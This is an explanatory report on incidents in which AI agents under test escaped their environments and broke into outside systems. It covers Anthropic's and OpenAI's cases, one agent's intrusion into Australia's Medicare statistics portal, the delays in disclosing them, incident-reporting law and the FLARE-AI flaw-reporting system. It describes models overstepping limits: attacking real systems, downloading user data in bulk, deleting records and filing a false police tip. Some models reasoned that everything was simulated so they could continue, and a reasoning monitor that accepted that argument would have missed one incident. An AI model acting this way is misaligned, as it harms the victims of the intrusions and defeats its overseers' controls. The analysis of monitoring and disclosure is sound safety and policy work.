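Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after finding the incidents. It reached two of them, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic published its post on 30 July without having reached the third. Publishing then seems right, because the post named no victims and waiting would have kept other developers from checking their own tests.

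It is less clear who counted as affected. Anthropic's "three organisations" include the security company, but the malicious package also ran on 14 other systems. Anthropic told the PyPI team and later wrote that it had notified all affected parties. Neither statement makes clear whether it had found and contacted the owners of those 14 systems. The owners may want to check their machines even if the package did nothing further there.

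Anthropic said that, unlike OpenAI, it had discovered its incidents through a "proactive review". The review was proactive in that no victim had complained, but Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress who had questioned the company by letter, pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months. He saw nothing in Anthropic's reply to suggest that the company's systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also complained that Anthropic had not answered whether anyone noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, an obvious question after OpenAI's account of the warnings it missed in May and June.

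### What Anthropic changed by 31 August

Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also suspended some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August, both sets of tests and most of the training had resumed, but some of the high-risk training environments had yet to be reviewed.

Anthropic's most important change is probably an automatic monitor for tests. If a model tries to break out of its environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI reportedly had no such automatic stop when an agent escaped in September. Anthropic's monitor can stop an escape without anyone answering an alert, but only if it detects the escape.

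Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests into stronger isolation, and set conditions for every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

1. Tests should run without internet access by default, and the tester should verify this before each one.
2. Before a series of tests, the model should itself try to escape, under close supervision and with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
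3. The tester should confirm that the exercise can be solved. A model whose target is offline will often look for another one.
4. The instructions should state which systems are in scope, and should give orders ("You should not access the internet") in place of claims about the environment.
5. A monitor that knows the scope should watch the model throughout, end the exercise if the model leaves it, and alert a person.

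The fourth condition takes almost no effort and fixes an obvious flaw. A model told that it has no internet access has reason to treat anything it reaches as part of the exercise, and if the claim is false, it has no rule to follow. An order still applies when the environment is misconfigured. The third condition resembles OpenAI's response to the impossible tasks in ExploitGym.

Since April, Anthropic had been running a company-wide security effort and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It concedes that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. A company trying to keep attackers out can easily overlook intrusions by its own models from a partner's machines. Anthropic's automated reviews had usually covered only a sample of test records, and only after the fact.

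### The fourth incident

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic had missed the incident in July because its search, which relied on AI agents to find the relevant records, overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the records of those tests in August while collecting material for an outside review by METR.

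Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records, about 2%, that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful check on the method, but it can't show how many others the method would miss, particularly those unlike the known ones.

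The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* dates the discovery to August, but Anthropic's post of 31 August discussed only three incidents of its own, besides AISI's. Two days later, Casar asked whether the company could confirm there were no more. Anthropic may have been notifying victims or checking what had happened, and either would be a good reason to withhold details for a week or two. It could still have said that the search was continuing and that the count might rise.

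The September assessment also changed the account of the earlier incidents, adding that Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July post had mentioned access to a database but no deletion. It is unclear whether the affected company already knew.

Anthropic revised its explanation as well. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. Its researchers later reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. It regrets using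 what Claude had written to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

In July, the internal research model had been the encouraging case because it stopped attacking on its own. When researchers reran the recorded test, the model kept attacking most of the time, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face breach also turned out to be wrong. Both companies had published within days, and each gave a cause it had not yet tested. Victims need to know quickly which systems a model entered and what it took. They can wait longer for the reasons, and a developer that guesses early will probably choose an explanation that suits it.

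Some of Anthropic's own tests suggest that the repairs help. The live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But a different kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. This is a problem for any developer that hopes to find old incidents by having one model read another's reasoning.

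More cases came out later in the autumn. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about a murder through a police website and that agents had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. Anthropic considered these cases less serious and their effects minimal, and it notified the agencies concerned. Philadelphia's police made the false tip public themselves. These cases don't contradict the September finding, which covered only cases at least as severe as the four, but they show how many incidents a threshold set by the developer can exclude.

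### The METR review

Anthropic's agreement with METR covers all four incidents and runs for eight weeks, or longer if both sides agree. METR may see records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information. These terms are much broader than OpenAI's were, and they allow METR to ask who noticed what before 23 July and whether anybody acted on it.

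In October Anthropic widened its arrangement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They may publish assessments of risks and incidents without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions of material such as customer data and legally privileged information. METR is not yet known to have published its findings on the four incidents, so Anthropic remains the main source on what its models did and how well its repairs work.

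### The Medicare portal

The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, it broke into Services Australia's portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

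Documents tabled in Australia's parliament in November made it possible to reconstruct the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, which are shown here in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion by this date | 54 |
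| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials have learned of it | 9 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the intrusion, in a review of what it described as billions of agent runs. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because its security team knew of the access by then and Services Australia did not. On 5 September, during those 29 days, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents (MLex, *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks*, 2026). The promise followed criticism over an earlier case involving a German wiki.

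OpenAI sent its email to an address where members of the public report security problems. Services Australia did not notice it for almost 36 hours, and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. The subject was a "security vulnerability", and the text began, "An OpenAI model identified a way to make the server carry out instructions", as a researcher might write when reporting a bug to a vendor. It went on to explain that the model had read internal files and created a small test file, but someone sorting reports could easily have taken it for another tip about a weakness. OpenAI was reporting an incident that its own agent had caused, and the agency needed to know that an intrusion had already happened so that it could preserve its logs and tell ministers.

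At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him conceding that the response "was not good enough". Asked why nobody had called a minister, he said staff had considered the matter technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

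That explains the choice of address but not the 29-day delay. Another of Kwon's remarks, that OpenAI had learned it is "better to inform, even with partial information", suggests that staff held the notice back while they worked out what had happened. If so, Services Australia lost a month while OpenAI looked for details that the agency was better placed to find, since it had the server.

The delay also caused political damage. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government was formally informed. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the intrusion then. The tabled messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the intrusion before they were ready.

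Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now notifies an affected party immediately, even if it does not fully understand what happened. It also monitors models in real time during tests, and was reviewing tests going back to November 2025 for other breaches. A week before the hearing, it had alerted the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, probably mostly because OpenAI detected the intrusion while it was recent. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no Australian breaches.

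### What the law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament that notification was at their discretion. Three sets of rules elsewhere set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, covers much the same companies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but gives signatories a recognised way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta declined.

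| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| What developers must report | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | Much the same | "Serious incidents", including death, serious harm to health or property, disrupted infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches |
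| To whom | State Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
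| Must the developer tell the victim? | No | No | No |
| Must the developer tell the public? | No; the state publishes anonymised totals yearly from 2027 | No; the new office reports yearly | No |

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts. Two cover death or bodily injury, one when someone tampers with or steals a model's weights and the other when the developer loses control of the model. Another covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The last covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into a company's systems and copies its database falls outside all four unless it also does far more damage or deceives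 its developer.

Fortune (2026) wrote in September that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. This is too broad, because SB 53 was already in force, although it usually does not require disclosure of intrusions like these. Fortune also attributes the European deadlines to Article 55 of the AI Act, but Article 55 only requires developers to report "without undue delay". The specific numbers of days come from the code of practice.

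The European rules have been used at least once. In September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the German wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. Such a system allows a regulator to check a company but gives the public no way to check either of them.

Ordinary data-breach laws do not ensure that people affected by these intrusions are told. They generally require the organisation that held the data to notify the people concerned, which it cannot do if it does not know that anyone got in.

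### Applying the deadlines to the Medicare case

None of the three clearly covers the Medicare intrusion. SB 53 was in force and applies to unreleased models, but the agent is not known to have injured anyone, caused a catastrophe or deceived OpenAI. The RAISE Act had not taken effect, and its amended definition would probably exclude the event as well. (The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 came closer. It included a model acting on its own without a user's request, provided that this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.)

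The EU code comes closest to covering this intrusion, because it applies to serious cybersecurity breaches. But OpenAI had not put this internal model on the European market, the victim was outside the EU, and reading some files on a statistics server may not count as a serious breach.

If the rules had applied anyway, the clock would have started when OpenAI learned of the intrusion, on 12 August at the latest.

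| Rule | Deadline | Last day to report | OpenAI's email of 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | 27 August | 14 days late |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | 24 days late |
| New York | 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days late |

OpenAI would have missed all three deadlines, and by more if it had discovered the intrusion before 12 August. Even if sent in time, its email would not have satisfied any of these rules, because it went to Services Australia. A compliant report would have gone to an office in California, New York or Brussels, none of which would have had a duty to pass it on to the Australian government, so OpenAI could have met every deadline without telling the victim.

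The deadlines also leave out the longest part of the delay, because all three run from when the developer becomes aware of an incident. The 54 days before 12 August would not have counted. The deadline never starts for a developer that never searches its old test records. Developers therefore also need a duty to monitor tests as they run, or at least to search the records within a set time. Anthropic was able to tell its victims within three days of finding the July incidents, but three months had passed since the earliest of them.

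### New rules in Australia and the United States

Australia's government commissioned a rapid review of the Medicare case, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes plans to require AI companies to report breaches and to create a regulator that could test models and impose significant penalties. The government intends to introduce a bill in 2027.

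The recommendation is more cautious than the announcement. It is for the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The reporting would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published text creates no new duty and sets no start date. Late disclosure prompted the review, but the government released its recommendations without its findings, so the public does not have the review's account of what went wrong.

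In the United States, the Trump administration responded to Anthropic's later cases by telling AI companies to notify victims and repair the damage. The Insider's article describes this as both a call and an obligation, so it is unclear whether a company could be penalised for ignoring it. Unlike the three sets of reporting rules, the administration's response covers the victims.

Australia's bill could settle when affected organisations are told by requiring developers to notify them within a few days of discovering an intrusion, even with only partial information, and to send the regulator a fuller report later. Its drafters also have to decide how to treat companies that report themselves. HeadTopics reports that companies that do so in time can expect some protection from penalties. After California's lawsuit against OpenAI, that protection may do as much as the deadline to get developers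 to report. If it is too generous, a company could escape the consequences of careless testing just by reporting each intrusion on time.

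## FLARE-AI: one report for many developers

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' chatbots has to report it to each company separately, usually on a different form. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, many finders instead email one developer and never hear what happened, or post the jailbreak on social media. A public post reaches all the developers at once, but it also reaches attackers.

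Since 2024, overlapping groups of researchers have made several proposals to deal with this. The latest is FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), a website meant to send one report to every developer whose product has the flaw. It opened to the public as a demo in July 2026.

### A panel for disputed reports

In 2024 Cattell and colleagues proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, which adapts the practices of software security to models that everyone expects to make some mistakes. A developer learns almost nothing from a report that a spam filter missed one email, but a reliable way to get past the filter is worth reporting. To separate the two, the developer publishes an extended model card, which describes the system's purpose and known limits. Unexpected behaviour outside that description counts as a flaw.

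The finder submits sample inputs and outputs and argues that they contradict the card. The developer checks whether the samples support the claim, then accepts or rejects the report. If the developer rejects it, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data that the developer won't show the finder. Once the developer or the panel accepts a report, the reporting system keeps the samples and reruns them on later versions.

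Because the developer writes the card, it can exclude any known problem that it doesn't intend to fix, or can't fix, within a year. A company could therefore avoid most reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues partly address this by bringing a purpose into scope if enough people use the model for it, whether or not the developer planned for it, but they don't say how many people is enough. Their definition is also awkward for shared flaws, because the same behaviour can count as a flaw in one company's model and not in another's.

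### The test at DEF CON

The group tried parts of this process in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, Cattell admits that the original paper left out the drawbacks, mostly because the process was untested.

Participants looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful content. The organisers deliberately gave OLMo a model card with unachievable claims, so participants had many flaws to find. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants prepared 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

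The judges sent most reports back at the first check. These reports typically showed one prompt producing one harmful answer, which proves that a model can fail but not how often it does. To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then submitted so many single-prompt jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day.

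The original standard and the later change both annoyed one security engineer, but he went on to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. Small rewards attracted many weak reports, but also some of the best ones.

Judging took a lot of work, because each report needed something like a small peer review and some needed legal expertise. The organisers' software helped by logging every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts.

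The reports exposed a mistake in how the organisers had connected the two models. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, although a fixed refusal would have been safer. Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. In response, the judges changed the model card to rule out legal advice.

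McGregor and colleagues think this change makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistake of lawyers who had filed court papers citing invented cases. That seems optimistic, since a lawyer would have to read the card first, and the model itself had not changed. The change is also nearly the opposite of Cattell and colleagues' proposal to bring common uses into scope and deal with the flaws.

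The event apparently did not test the independent panel. Longpre and colleagues write that such a panel settled disputes there, but McGregor and colleagues, who ran the judging, describe a panel drawn from the Allen Institute and its partner in OLMo's safety programme. Volunteers helped participants argue their case. The developer was therefore judging flaws in its own model, as in an ordinary bounty. Only one developer took part, so the event also could not show how companies would handle a flaw they share.

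### Safe harbour and a coordination centre

Shared flaws were central to *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors. Longpre and Appel summarise its proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Researchers would use a standard report that states how to reproduce the flaw and, for harmful answers, how often they occur. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover safety as well as security and accept anonymous reports. They would also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules.

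Researchers need this promise because a company's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection. Measuring how often a jailbreak works may take hundreds of automated runs, so a researcher could break the terms by gathering the statistics that a good report should contain. Longpre and Appel want developers to rule out legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the rules for testing.

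A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, which is a problem when models from different companies share a flaw. OpenAI's promise doesn't protect a researcher who tries the same jailbreak on a competitor's model. She needs a separate promise from each developer whose model she tests, and has to follow each developer's rules. McGregor and colleagues want independent testers to be protected even where a developer has no reporting programme. That would probably take a law, since such a developer has promised nothing.

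Testers can also set rules for themselves. Transluce, a testing organisation, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* under which it warns developers about universal jailbreaks before publishing them, as it does with ordinary security vulnerabilities.

The 2025 paper's most ambitious proposal was a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would pass each report to the developers, model hosts, app makers and government agencies concerned, and to the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay and help settle requests for more time. CERT/CC does much the same for ordinary software. FLARE-AI supplies the standard report and the routing but leaves finders and recipients to agree on a publication date.

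### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Before building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. Four took reports for Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and the rest belonged to government agencies, coordinators, incident databases and similar bodies. Their forms ranged from 7 fields, for OpenAI's security bounty, to 53, for the non-profit MITRE. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports.

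Between June and August 2025 the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, nine of them at AI companies. Some of the experts were security researchers, who tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found. The survey and the consultation identified five problems.

| Problem | Example | FLARE-AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right channel | Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's forms | A page describing 15 reporting systems |
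| Knowing what counts | Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but its bounty accepts only three | Accept every kind of flaw and incident |
| Collecting useful details | Only two forms ask whether the finder has published the flaw or plans to | Six required fields, with up to 30 in all, shown only when relevant |
| Sharing reports | Recipients have no common format that software can read | One machine-readable report for all recipients |
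| Illegal material | Few forms explain what to do about child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess | Refuse the report and direct the finder to the authorities |

The third problem is that finders wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one. FLARE-AI therefore requires little information and gives finders the option to add more.

The fourth is only partly a matter of format. Eight of the 12 systems had some process for sharing reports or coordinating disclosure, and three of those were for reports to AI developers, but commercial rivalry probably still discourages developers from warning one another. Making reports easier to send won't make a company willing to help a rival. FLARE-AI avoids this problem by letting the finder send the report to everyone, so no company has to pass it on.

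Some of the survey is already out of date, because the researchers looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, before OpenAI opened its safety bounty. They also concede that they consulted mostly North American and European organisations.

### One jailbreak and three developers

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets chatbots from three companies to write working malware. She tries it 40 times on each, and it succeeds 30 times on company A's chatbot, 18 times on B's and 4 times on C's.

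FLARE-AI takes her through eight steps. The first consists of three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm? (No.)
- Could someone with bad intent use it? (Yes.)
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material? (No. A yes would end the report here.)

Based on these answers, the form classifies the flaw as a vulnerability, and a later question covers what an attacker would need to exploit it. Some developers would dispute calling a jailbreak a vulnerability, but she can report it without settling that disagreement.

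In the second step she selects the three affected products and can give her contact details. In later steps she chooses the kinds of harm before describing what happened, because the designers wanted the categories to guide the description. She rates the severity for individuals and for society separately, since a flaw that hardly matters to one user can be serious across millions. The form links to the companies' usage policies so that she can see which rules the flaw may break. She can also explain how to reproduce the flaw, attach evidence, and say when she plans to publish.

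Her success rates matter most to C, because the jailbreak worked on C's model in only 10% of tries. C's engineers could try it ten times, see it fail each time and close the report as a false alarm. The format allows such statistics, but Longpre and colleagues' sample report gives one prevalence rating for the whole report, so she would probably have to give the three rates in her description.

In the eighth step she downloads the report and chooses who receives it. The form has already selected the three developers, along with relevant coordinators and incident databases. She should deselect any public database until the flaw is fixed. FLARE-AI is designed to send full details to developers and only public information to databases. However, one of its two file formats includes a copy of the entire original report, which the software would have to remove before sending the file to a database.

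She has filled in six required fields. If the three companies were Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, their separate forms would have required between 19 and 23, counting OpenAI's form for harmful content. But Zhu and colleagues say that the demo delivers reports to only a few organisations. For the others, it produces a file and a list of recipients, so she may still have to contact the companies herself, though she has to write the description only once.

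### Too many reports, too many recipients

Easier reporting may bring in more bad reports. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of Humane Intelligence PBC, raised this concern in an interview for *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026). The flood of $50 jailbreaks at DEF CON suggests she is right. Sending each report to several recipients makes the problem worse. If finders write 200 reports and send each to five organisations, those organisations have 1,000 reports to check between them.

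To keep this manageable, FLARE-AI's opening questions sort reports by type, and recipients can use software to send each report to the right team. This should reduce sorting time, but it doesn't show whether a claim is true. After DEF CON, McGregor and colleagues recommended a reputation system that would filter reports by each finder's record. FLARE-AI lets people report anonymously, which protects them but leaves little on which to base a reputation. It also has no equivalent of the DEF CON log, which stopped people from reporting only their successes.

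Some of the security researchers consulted suggested detecting reports that differ only slightly in wording. Longpre and colleagues do not list this among their major design changes. Having a coordinator check each shared flaw once and pass on the valid reports might be more efficient than having five companies each check the same flaw.

Wider sharing also makes leaks more likely. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. They respond that FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally and that the finder controls who gets them. This protects against theft from FLARE-AI, but not against theft from its recipients. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking a report before the flaw was fixed, the chance of at least one leak would be about 3% with three recipients and 11% with twelve.

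That risk is often worth taking, because a company that nobody warns stays exposed for longer. It is harder to justify for a jailbreak that attackers are unlikely to find on their own. In that case, the finder should probably tell only the affected developers and one coordinator. The secrecy terms of a private bounty may prevent some finders from warning anyone else.

FLARE-AI also doesn't stop A from publishing the jailbreak before B and C have fixed it. The form has a field for when the finder plans to publish, but filling it in doesn't make the three competitors agree on a date.

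FLARE-AI doesn't oblige anyone who receives a report to reply or fix anything. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a tool for coordination, not legal compliance, and it doesn't prepare reports for regulators. It also lacks the appeals panel that Cattell and colleagues wanted, so it doesn't help a finder whose report a company rejects.

Finders can still put pressure on a slow company by going public. But FLARE-AI has no route to public disclosure, a significant omission given that nine of the 12 existing systems in the researchers' comparison have some route. Longpre and colleagues cite research on ordinary software in which disclosure greatly sped up the release of patches. That supports giving vendors a reason to expect publicity, which sending private reports to more developers does not do.

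A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 could add some of that pressure. Knight reports that it would require NIST to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database of them. Members of the FLARE-AI group, who advised on the bill, argue that the database would encourage developers to fix flaws and let users compare the safety of different systems. Knight doesn't mention any requirement for developers to fix the flaws listed.

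### Who receives the reports

Longpre and colleagues say that several of the organisations they consulted have committed to receiving reports through FLARE-AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all helped design it, but it is unclear whether any of the three accepted reports directly by late 2026. It is also unclear how many organisations had joined since the July launch.

Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes a connection between FLARE-AI and VINCE, the system that CERT/CC uses to coordinate software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC staff and the university's AI security response team will review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue a CVE and a public notice.

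This may be the most useful route for the hypothetical jailbreak. CERT/CC could check it once, contact all three developers and propose a common publication date, which would do much of the work of the missing coordination centre. The university overstates how new this is in saying that AI lacked a formal reporting route until now. CERT/CC had already published two jailbreaks affecting several companies in April 2025, and anyone could report to it directly. CERT/CC's form has 13 required fields, so FLARE-AI saves a little typing for someone who already knows about CERT/CC. It will be more useful to people who had never heard of CERT/CC, who include many AI researchers, according to the survey.

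There is no known evidence that FLARE-AI has led to faster fixes. Longpre and colleagues leave its effects on reporting, triage and coordination to future research. Their trials with security researchers helped make the form easier to use by identifying confusing terms and missing options, but could not show what happens after someone submits it.

A fair test of FLARE-AI would measure how long it takes for every affected developer to fix a shared flaw. FLARE-AI may make no difference to A, which would have received the researcher's email anyway. B and C would benefit if they heard about the jailbreak on the same day as A instead of two months later. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, so it can't easily supply the dates this test needs. CERT/CC or the developers would have to publish when each report arrived and when each company fixed the flaw.
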